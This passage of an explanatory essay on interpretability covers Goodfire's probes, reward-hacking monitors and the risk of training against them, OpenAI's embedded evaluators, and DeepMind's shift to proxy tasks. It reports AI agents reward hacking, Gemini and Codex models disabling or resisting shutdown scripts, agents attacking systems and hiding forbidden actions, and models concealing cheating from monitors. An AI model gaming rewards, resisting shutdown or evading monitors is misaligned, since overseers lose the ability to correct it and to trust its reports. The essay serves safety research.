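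Raw activity worked better than autoencoder features when the researchers tested on English alone, using artificial messages like those in training. So the result does not establish that autoencoder features make better detectors in general, and another customer would have to repeat the comparison on its own data. The comparison between languages is also slightly flawed, because the researchers used different autoencoders for it.

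Goodfire also compared the probe with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that it had fine-tuned for the task. The two did equally well at marking exactly where each piece of personal data began and ended. DeBERTa did better on a looser measure, which counted a piece as found if the detector flagged at least half of it. The exact measure is probably closer to what Rakuten needs, since a filter that removes only half an address still exposes the rest. Still, fine-tuning DeBERTa is a conventional method that does not look inside a larger model, and it did at least as well as the probe on both measures.

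To its credit, Goodfire reports this and recommends fine-tuning instead in some contexts. Its case for probes is mostly about convenience. A company that already runs a small model beside its main one can add a probe for, say, medical details at almost no cost and without affecting its existing probes. With fine-tuning, it would have to retrain the detector or run a second one.

Probes also compare well with the common practice of asking a language model whether a text contains personal data. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 51 percent on a measure that combines how much personal data a method finds with what share of its alarms are correct. A probe using the same model's activity scored 96 percent. Larger models did about as well as the probe when asked, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much to run and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much. Goodfire's page for prospective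 customers gives the range as 15 to 500 times. Those models are now old, but the reason for the saving still applies: a probe adds very little computation to a small model. A probe on the model's raw activity saves just as much as one that uses an autoencoder.

Goodfire's only claim about explanation is that autoencoder features help developers check whether a probe has learned something meaningful or an accidental pattern in the training data. This could be valuable because a probe trained on artificial messages might learn to detect names only after "my name is", and a list of the features it used might reveal that before it reached customers. The researchers write that the features in Rakuten's probe were very interpretable, but they left those results out of the publication. They measured detection in detail, and Rakuten deployed the probe based on those measurements.

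A buyer who looks only at detection scores, and doesn't ask why an alarm went off, may be better off giving up some interpretability. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) built detectors of harmful text from single neurons, which they chose by reading what activated each neuron. These detectors generally did better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

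### Monitors for agents that cheat

Goodfire next built detectors for the behaviour of AI models themselves. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and an agent sometimes gets the reward without doing the work, for example by copying an answer key. This is called reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) examined three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent tests. It found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs, depending on the model and the test.

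They looked for an internal sign of cheating with the simple method that had beaten autoencoders in AxBench. They took the average difference in the model's activity between short artificial examples of code with and without cheating. This difference defines a direction, and the model's activity can point along it more or less strongly.

To find out what the direction represented, the researchers searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another was about a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, and cheated by hiding the information it would need later. These passages suggest that the direction represents cheating in general, because it came from examples of code but also responded to prose about cheating.

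Goodfire concludes that models "know" when they are reward hacking, and puts the word in quotation marks. The passages support only the weaker claim that the direction is active when a text is about gaming a measure. A model might also activate it while considering a shortcut and deciding against it. A tester would need to compare runs where the model cheats with runs where it considers cheating but doesn't, and only suppressing the direction would show whether it helps cause the cheating. A customer who wants an alarm may not care about either question if the alarm goes off at the right times.

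The commercial case for probes is based on the volume of AI activity to check. An Anthropic investigation into cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read. Goodfire considers a second language model too slow and expensive to check everything agents do, and reports that its probes catch cases that a second model misses when reading the agent's written reasoning.

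When Goodfire released its monitors in October 2026, the press reported that they caught 93 percent of malicious sessions on Kimi K3. A monitor's usefulness depends just as much on its false alarms. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 sessions are malicious, and its monitor catches 93 of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. If it flagged 0.1 percent of the harmless sessions instead, about half the alarms would be real.

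Even with the worse monitor, the company could save a lot of money by having a second model read only the 1,092 flagged sessions and skip the other 98,908. But the skipped sessions would include seven malicious ones, which nobody would check again.

Test results can also make a monitor look better than it is if the fault is very common in the test. In the agent tests in Goodfire's September study, half or more of the runs involved reward hacking, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would be right at least half the time. A customer whose agents rarely cheat would learn little from that score, and should ask separately how often the monitor misses cheating and how often it raises false alarms.

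### What a detection score leaves out

A detection score depends on the labels, which reflect someone's decision about what counts as the fault. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include copying a memorised solution word for word, which is clearly cheating if the instructions forbid it. They also include recognising a test and reasoning about hidden checks, which a model might also do without cheating. If a customer defines reward hacking differently, a monitor with an excellent score may flag behaviour the customer doesn't object to.

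The score also covers only the kinds of fault that the labelled set contains. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company's staff began using a model built for long tasks, it failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model, then used the failures to write new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. A probe trained and scored on the old list of faults might have caught some of the new ones, but OpenAI could not have known from its score whether it would.

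Laboratories nonetheless have good reasons to want such monitors. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how models work, but now focuses more on research that can help safety work within about 18 months. Two of its priorities are monitoring misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of bad behaviour. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

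This makes probes more useful but harder to check. Rakuten's test set had correct labels because a person can see that "Tanaka" is a surname. To label a run as cheating, someone has to work out what the agent did and sometimes what it was trying to do, and written reasoning is among the best evidence for that. As that reasoning becomes less informative, testers will have more trouble finding the subtle cases that matter most for testing a probe. Customers can demand accuracy only to the extent that they have labelled incidents to measure it with.

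### Tracing bad behaviour to training examples

After a detector flags a problem, the developer still has to find the cause. In September 2026 Ai2, a laboratory that releases its language models along with their training data, described Goodfire's work on this task in preference training. In this kind of training, developers show a model better and worse answers to the same request and train it to favour the better ones. Goodfire used Ai2's open data and tools to predict how the training would change a model's behaviour. It also traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains in ability.

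An explanation of this kind gives a buyer more information than a probe's score, and the buyer can test it. If particular examples taught the model to misbehave, removing or correcting them and training again should stop the misbehaviour. If the misbehaviour continues, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. This test works like the perturbation test for credit refusals, but changes the training data instead of the input.

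It has the same weakness that arises with Shanklin and colleagues' penalty that either of two factors can trigger. If two groups of examples each teach the same fault, removing only one will leave the fault in place, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the removed group was harmless.

Tracing explains how a model acquired a tendency, but the mechanism behind a particular decision, which is what a lender must explain, may remain unknown. Tracing is often more useful to a developer, because it can change the training data. But checking the explanation requires the data and enough computing power to repeat the training. Ai2 publishes its data, so outsiders can check Goodfire's findings. A customer that rents access to a closed model cannot check such findings and would have to take the developer's word for what caused a fault.

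### Goodfire's researchers inside OpenAI

According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's staff spent the summer of 2026 trying to understand how its AI agents had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. During that time its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, whose investors include Anthropic. They discussed a possible acquisition for more than $5 billion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that they also discussed a partnership, and that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire who studies individual neurons.

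Goodfire reportedly turned the acquisition down because it thought it could do more good, or at least be more valuable, on its own. It still went to work for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced that four outside organisations, Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, would work within the company. Each may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training), depending on what it needs.

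Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of Goodfire's work with OpenAI. Goodfire will bring interpretability researchers and its own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Goodfire will also publish "learnings and findings" as the work goes on.

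The other assessors have greater obligations to report to the public. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports and has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, with findings reported to both OpenAI and the public.

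OpenAI presents all four as independent evaluators, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair given the published terms. Contract work of this kind may still produce more faithful explanations than a public assessment would. An engineer debugging a training run wants the true cause, because a fix based on a false one will fail. OpenAI's researchers have the model, data and computing power to test Goodfire's explanations. Unlike the refused applicant, who never deals with the people who wrote her letter, they will still be working with Goodfire if a fix fails.

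The public is in a weaker position because it will learn only what the two companies publish. If Goodfire finds that a model has learned to behave differently when it recognises a test, OpenAI's engineers will want every detail, but the public may not hear of it. The promise to publish "learnings and findings" does not specify which ones, and a general lesson about technique would satisfy it as well as a troubling fact about a model that customers are using. A customer of Goodfire's, or a company that has recently tried to buy it, could also influence what it publishes without asking for a false statement. Goodfire reportedly refused more than $5 billion, which is some evidence that money alone does not decide what it does.

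Access is also in dispute. In September, Altman promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the promise, though he welcomes the programme and considers all four organisations good choices. The restrictions may matter less for debugging than for an independent assessment, because OpenAI has every reason to show Goodfire whatever it needs to work on a particular bug. An assessor looking for problems that nobody at the company has noticed needs the freedom to choose what to examine.

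### Whether to train on the signal

A laboratory that can detect cheating inside a model will be tempted to train the cheating away. In its simplest form, it would add the probe's score to whatever the training is already trying to reduce:

$$\text{total penalty} = \text{task error} + \lambda\,p$$

Here *p* is the probe's score and λ sets how much it counts. Training changes the model in whatever way lowers the total. The model may stop cheating, as the laboratory wants, or it may keep cheating while its internal activity changes so that the probe no longer responds. The score falls in both cases, so the laboratory cannot tell from the score which has happened.

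Researchers have reason to worry about the second outcome. OpenAI's earlier work on obfuscated reward hacking found that models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning could keep cheating without showing it there. Goodfire founders Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath were asked about this worry in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. They agree that in alignment research "paranoia is a way of life", and that their methods for shaping a model's training from inside are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

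They still think the research is worth doing because AI is advancing quickly and researchers should explore every possible route to understanding and controlling it. They also object to ordinary training, in which developers supply data and rewards and hope that the model learns the right lesson. Latent Space, another podcast that interviewed Goodfire staff, reports this complaint as "slurping supervision through a straw." The problem is real, but a ban on internal signals would not solve it, because a model trained only on its outputs is also under pressure to look good to whoever grades them.

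The founders also argue that the outcome depends on the details of the method. Goodfire has used a probe to train a model to make fewer false statements. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the probe read a frozen copy of the model rather than the one being trained. Goodfire hoped this would make it easier for the model to learn to be accurate than to find a way around the probe.

Using a frozen copy is a sensible precaution. The copy processes the text that the new model writes, so changes in the new model's internal activity cannot lower the score unless they also change the text. This prevents the most direct way for the signal to become unreliable. The method could still fail, because the text could change in ways that the copy scores incorrectly, and a method that works for factual errors may not work for an agent that cheats over many steps.

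A laboratory that trains on a probe is much like the regulator in Blattner and colleagues' model. It gains control over what the probe measures but may know less than before about everything else.

The loss would matter most for safety work. The probes that detected hidden triggers in the secure-code models were used on models that had not been trained against them. They may not be as accurate on a model trained to avoid setting off a probe. Keeping a second probe in reserve would help somewhat, but if both probes learned to detect the same fault from similar examples, they may rely on the same signal and fail together.

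Developers can also use a probe without penalizing the model for triggering it. In its work on reward hacking, Goodfire suggests pausing a run when the probe is triggered, or looking for broken and impossible tasks that encourage cheating and repairing them before training continues. Some pressure remains, because developers who keep adjusting the tasks until the probe is no longer triggered are also selecting for models that don't trigger it, but it is much weaker and a person looks at each fault. Until someone has shown that probes stay accurate after models are trained against them, this seems the better way to use them in the largest models.

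OpenAI's terms for Goodfire mention monitoring, debugging and alignment, which could include using a probe's signal as an alarm or using it to train the model. Goodfire has a commercial interest in both because it can sell the same signal for either use. After training, alarms may fall because the model has improved or because the probe has stopped working, and a customer who only counts alarms will be satisfied either way. To find out which happened, the customer would need to collect new incidents discovered after the training without the probe, then check how many the probe still catches.

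## Google DeepMind's turn from full explanation to tested usefulness

Goodfire moved from a tool for exploring a model's internals to detectors whose results a customer can count. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team made a similar move without an interpretability product to sell, so customer demand may not fully explain Goodfire's change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and would instead judge its research by whether it helped with particular safety problems.

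### The experiment on sparse autoencoders

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activity as a short list of features. Nobody has a list of the model's true features to check these against, so the researchers looked for a practical task that autoencoders ought to do well. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025.

The task was to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. A probe trained on a model's raw activity can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples and fail when the requests change. The researchers expected a probe restricted to a few features to avoid this, because it would have to rely on the most important concepts.

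The researchers used layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 requests, then tested first on 1,014 similar ones and then on 3,850 of unfamiliar kinds. They wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks and made some harmless ones look dangerous, for example by asking the model to count the words in a harmful text. The unfamiliar requests came from other sources and used other disguises, such as an instruction to repeat the harmful text in capitals.

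The ordinary probe scored 1.0 out of 1 on the training requests and similar ones, and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used only one feature couldn't even fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features did very well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

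A further test suggests one reason. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself, the probe's score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar requests but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction evidently left out information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests.

The features did help find a fault in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this before the comparison. The correction also helped the ordinary probe, which slightly disadvantaged the autoencoders. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could expose such faults about as well. Two members of the DeepMind team also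 worked on that paper, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Sam Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not make a better detector, so the failure of the few-feature probes shows little about whether the features are right. This is a fair objection to the probe result, but the reconstruction test is harder to dismiss because it directly measures what the autoencoder lost. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that more than one experiment had changed his mind. He cited autoencoders' failures at several practical tasks and their many technical flaws, and he thought their few successes were mostly contrived or limited to exploration.

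Later work supports him. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, while accounting for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activity fairly well even when its features are mostly wrong.

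### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The DeepMind team concluded that it had spent 2024 improving the wrong measure, which was how closely an autoencoder with few active features reproduced a model's activity. Nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features became useful. The team had other reasons to change course. Existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act as agents. When researchers disabled one part of a model, other parts often compensated, which made the results hard to interpret. Newer models had also started to do things worth investigating, such as recognising when they were being tested.

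The team now starts from a long-term safety goal and picks a proxy task, something it can measure on today's models that should indicate progress towards the goal. The table lists three of the team's examples, with a way each could go wrong.

| Long-term goal | Proxy task | How a good result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop future models behaving differently when tested | Suppress a current model's awareness of tests | The intervention may itself cause the bad behaviour |
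| Find hidden goals in future models | Give a model a secret goal and let researchers who don't know it look for it | Searching the training texts may be enough to find it |
| Detect deception by future models | Catch current models lying, for instance about having faked a test | The detector may notice only open admissions such as "I should lie now" |

A proxy task can also be a prediction. A researcher who thinks she knows why a model misbehaves should be able to name a small change to the prompt that will stop it. The team wants these predictions to be about behaviour, so it gives more weight to a finding like "steering in this direction increases blackmail" than to a feature whose label and example passages suggest awareness of tests. This is a sound rule, given the trouble with labels on features like Ember's.

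The other rule, which the team calls method minimalism, is to try simple methods first. Its main example is a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down partway through a set of maths problems. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, rather than a wish to survive. After they added a sentence giving shutdown absolute priority, the model complied every time, so they did not need to examine its internals.

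The explanation led to a prediction that came true, which most explanations sold to lenders have not done. But it may not hold for other models. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification. Reading a model's reasoning also works less well when the model writes less of it down, as the newest models do.

Simple methods can also use a model's internals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but Google DeepMind reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested revealed misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 8 percent. The best suppression method used a direction taken from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Autoencoder features did not beat it, despite the work that had gone into developing them.

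### How much customers explain

The DeepMind team had no customers, but it also moved away from full explanation, because its experiments were disappointing. Others had similar results. AxBench, a comparison in which plain prompting easily beat autoencoders at steering, appeared two months before the March 2025 results and more than a year before Goodfire withdrew Ember. Some of what looks like market influence is therefore probably the result of technical failures that would have redirected the research anyway.

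The team still works for a company that sells AI models, and research that helps with the next Gemini is presumably easier to defend inside Google than a theory of neural networks. The researchers anticipated the suspicion that this influenced their change of direction. They answer that they have a lot of autonomy and that people outside the AI companies had argued for the same approach. Outsiders can check only the second claim.

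OpenAI sells models too, and in late 2025 some of its researchers were still pursuing full explanation, so selling models can influence a laboratory's research goals indirectly but does not determine them. Anthropic's interpretability team moved towards near-term safety work during 2026. Lindsey says one reason was that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Somebody had to find out why and explain it to the public. A laboratory that did not release its agents would have had fewer such incidents to investigate.

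Customers seem to have more influence on what a team does after giving up on full explanation than on the decision to give up. Goodfire built a filter for personal data because Rakuten needed one. DeepMind chose to study models' hidden goals and their awareness of being tested, which few software companies would pay anyone to study. The DeepMind team distinguishes applied interpretability, where the goal is to solve a current task, from work on proxy tasks, which stand in for problems with future models. Both are judged by results more than by understanding, but only the second targets the faults that worry safety researchers.

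### The case for full explanation

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, answered within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares the pragmatic approach to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works. The programmer doesn't know why the fix works, so she can't tell when it will stop working. If researchers understood why a safety method worked, they would have a better idea of which changes in future models might break it. This would also help them decide between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is well behaved or that it is only pretending to be.

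Gao agrees that research needs measurement but thinks full explanation can be measured too. Researchers can replace part of a model's activity with what their explanation predicts and check whether the model still works as well. He writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures available.

Gao does see progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a mechanism of over two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. OpenAI's newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it works by training new models with very few connections, and Gao only guesses that it would extend to existing models. One reader replied that a large model contains so much detail about the world that no person could ever fully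 understand it.

In a comment on the DeepMind statement, Richard Ngo doubted that researchers can plan for breakthroughs, arguing that Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would be useful for. He also feared that work on tests might drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and lab leaders. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that most progress comes in small steps.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that a team cannot pursue understanding and task scores at the same time, because the scores will take priority. *Balancing Rigor and Utility: A Review of a Pragmatic Vision* supports DeepMind's new approach but warns that the harder researchers optimise a proxy task, the further it may drift from the goal it stands in for. DeepMind gives the same warning and tells researchers to keep looking for ways their own proxies could fail.

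The more serious difficulty for safety is that a proxy task can only test for a fault somebody has already thought of, such as a planted trigger for insecure code. Researchers therefore cannot measure how well a method finds faults nobody has imagined, which is where understanding the whole model would be most valuable.

DeepMind's best answer is the hidden-goal task, because the people searching for the goal do not know what it is. But in the best-known version, the searchers had the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents. Marks, who worked on that version, acknowledges that an ordinary text search did well. The searchers would have had more difficulty if the model had picked up its goal from innocent-looking data.

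Marks attributes only about 35 percent of interpretability's value to finding problems nobody anticipated. He is more interested in known problems for which no one can collect clean examples. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it expects people to accept. A probe trained on examples where the two match may learn to detect either one. Understanding how the model arrives at its answers could help the developer distinguish them. Another researcher doubted that the problem would arise often, since a developer could put the same effort into creating better examples.

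DeepMind has the stronger argument on autoencoders, because a few practical tests revealed more about them than a year spent improving reconstruction scores. But that result doesn't show researchers how to look for faults they haven't imagined. The team accepts that some researchers should keep trying for full explanation, and disagrees mainly about how many.

### Whether single neurons are already readable

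Late in 2026, a Goodfire researcher argued that models had been fairly readable all along. A neuron is a small part of a network that produces one number for each token. Early researchers found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, most famously to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to separate these concepts.

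In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata rejects most of this. He counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimates that about 90 percent of these outputs in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023, which used an older model and weaker tools, had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

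Cammarata thinks most of the apparent muddle in what neurons respond to comes from how they develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these responses were unrelated. Cammarata also retrained an old image model with ordinary design improvements, and almost every neuron in its last layer became easy to interpret, whereas almost none had been before.

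The 90 percent figure is rough, as he admits, because it depends on how many weak responses one counts and on what counts as a single job. The second choice makes it easy to produce plausible explanations, since a clever reader can find a common theme in almost any list. The claim therefore needs tests that do not rely on the reader's judgment.

Goodfire sells interpretability work, so it gains if people believe that models are readable. But anyone can examine the neurons of an open model, and some of the supporting evidence comes from outside Goodfire. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's behaviour can be explained with as few neurons as autoencoder features. Arora and Wu also led the AxBench study.

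In November, Goodfire published stronger tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a newer Qwen model that uses only some of its neurons on each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neurons in use raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. From these descriptions, another model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. Replacing a neuron's strong responses with ones simulated from its description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing it.

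The simulation result is more impressive because a description that only sounded right would not keep the model working. The 95 percent figure comes from a test of telling a neuron's passages apart from random text, which is easier than telling them apart from near misses. The researchers also concede that some neurons have unrelated functions.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in error. Google's Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5 and 37.9 percent of their neurons, compared with 7.8 percent in Goodfire's test. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even if every neuron has a clear job, a person trying to follow a large model's decision has far more of them to read.

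In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. A list of the texts that activate this neuron would make it appear to have two functions, although it clearly has one. Its automatic description, based on what activates it, did not mention John.

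The sceptics mostly doubt how far all this goes. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that under 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings are understood. All three were responding to the essay, before the November studies, and Potts's criticism has since weakened somewhat.

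Hilton's argument has lost less force. Knowing what each neuron does is far from knowing how thousands of them produce a decision, and Cammarata himself says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that the results depend on the texts Goodfire used, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns new to the model. A hidden fault is most likely to show up on such unusual input.

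The neuron studies do offer one practical result of the kind DeepMind asks for. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap examined open models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Their analysis of the neurons suggested that most of the training methods had only hidden the knowledge, though a tester would naturally conclude from the models' lower scores on questions about it that it was gone.
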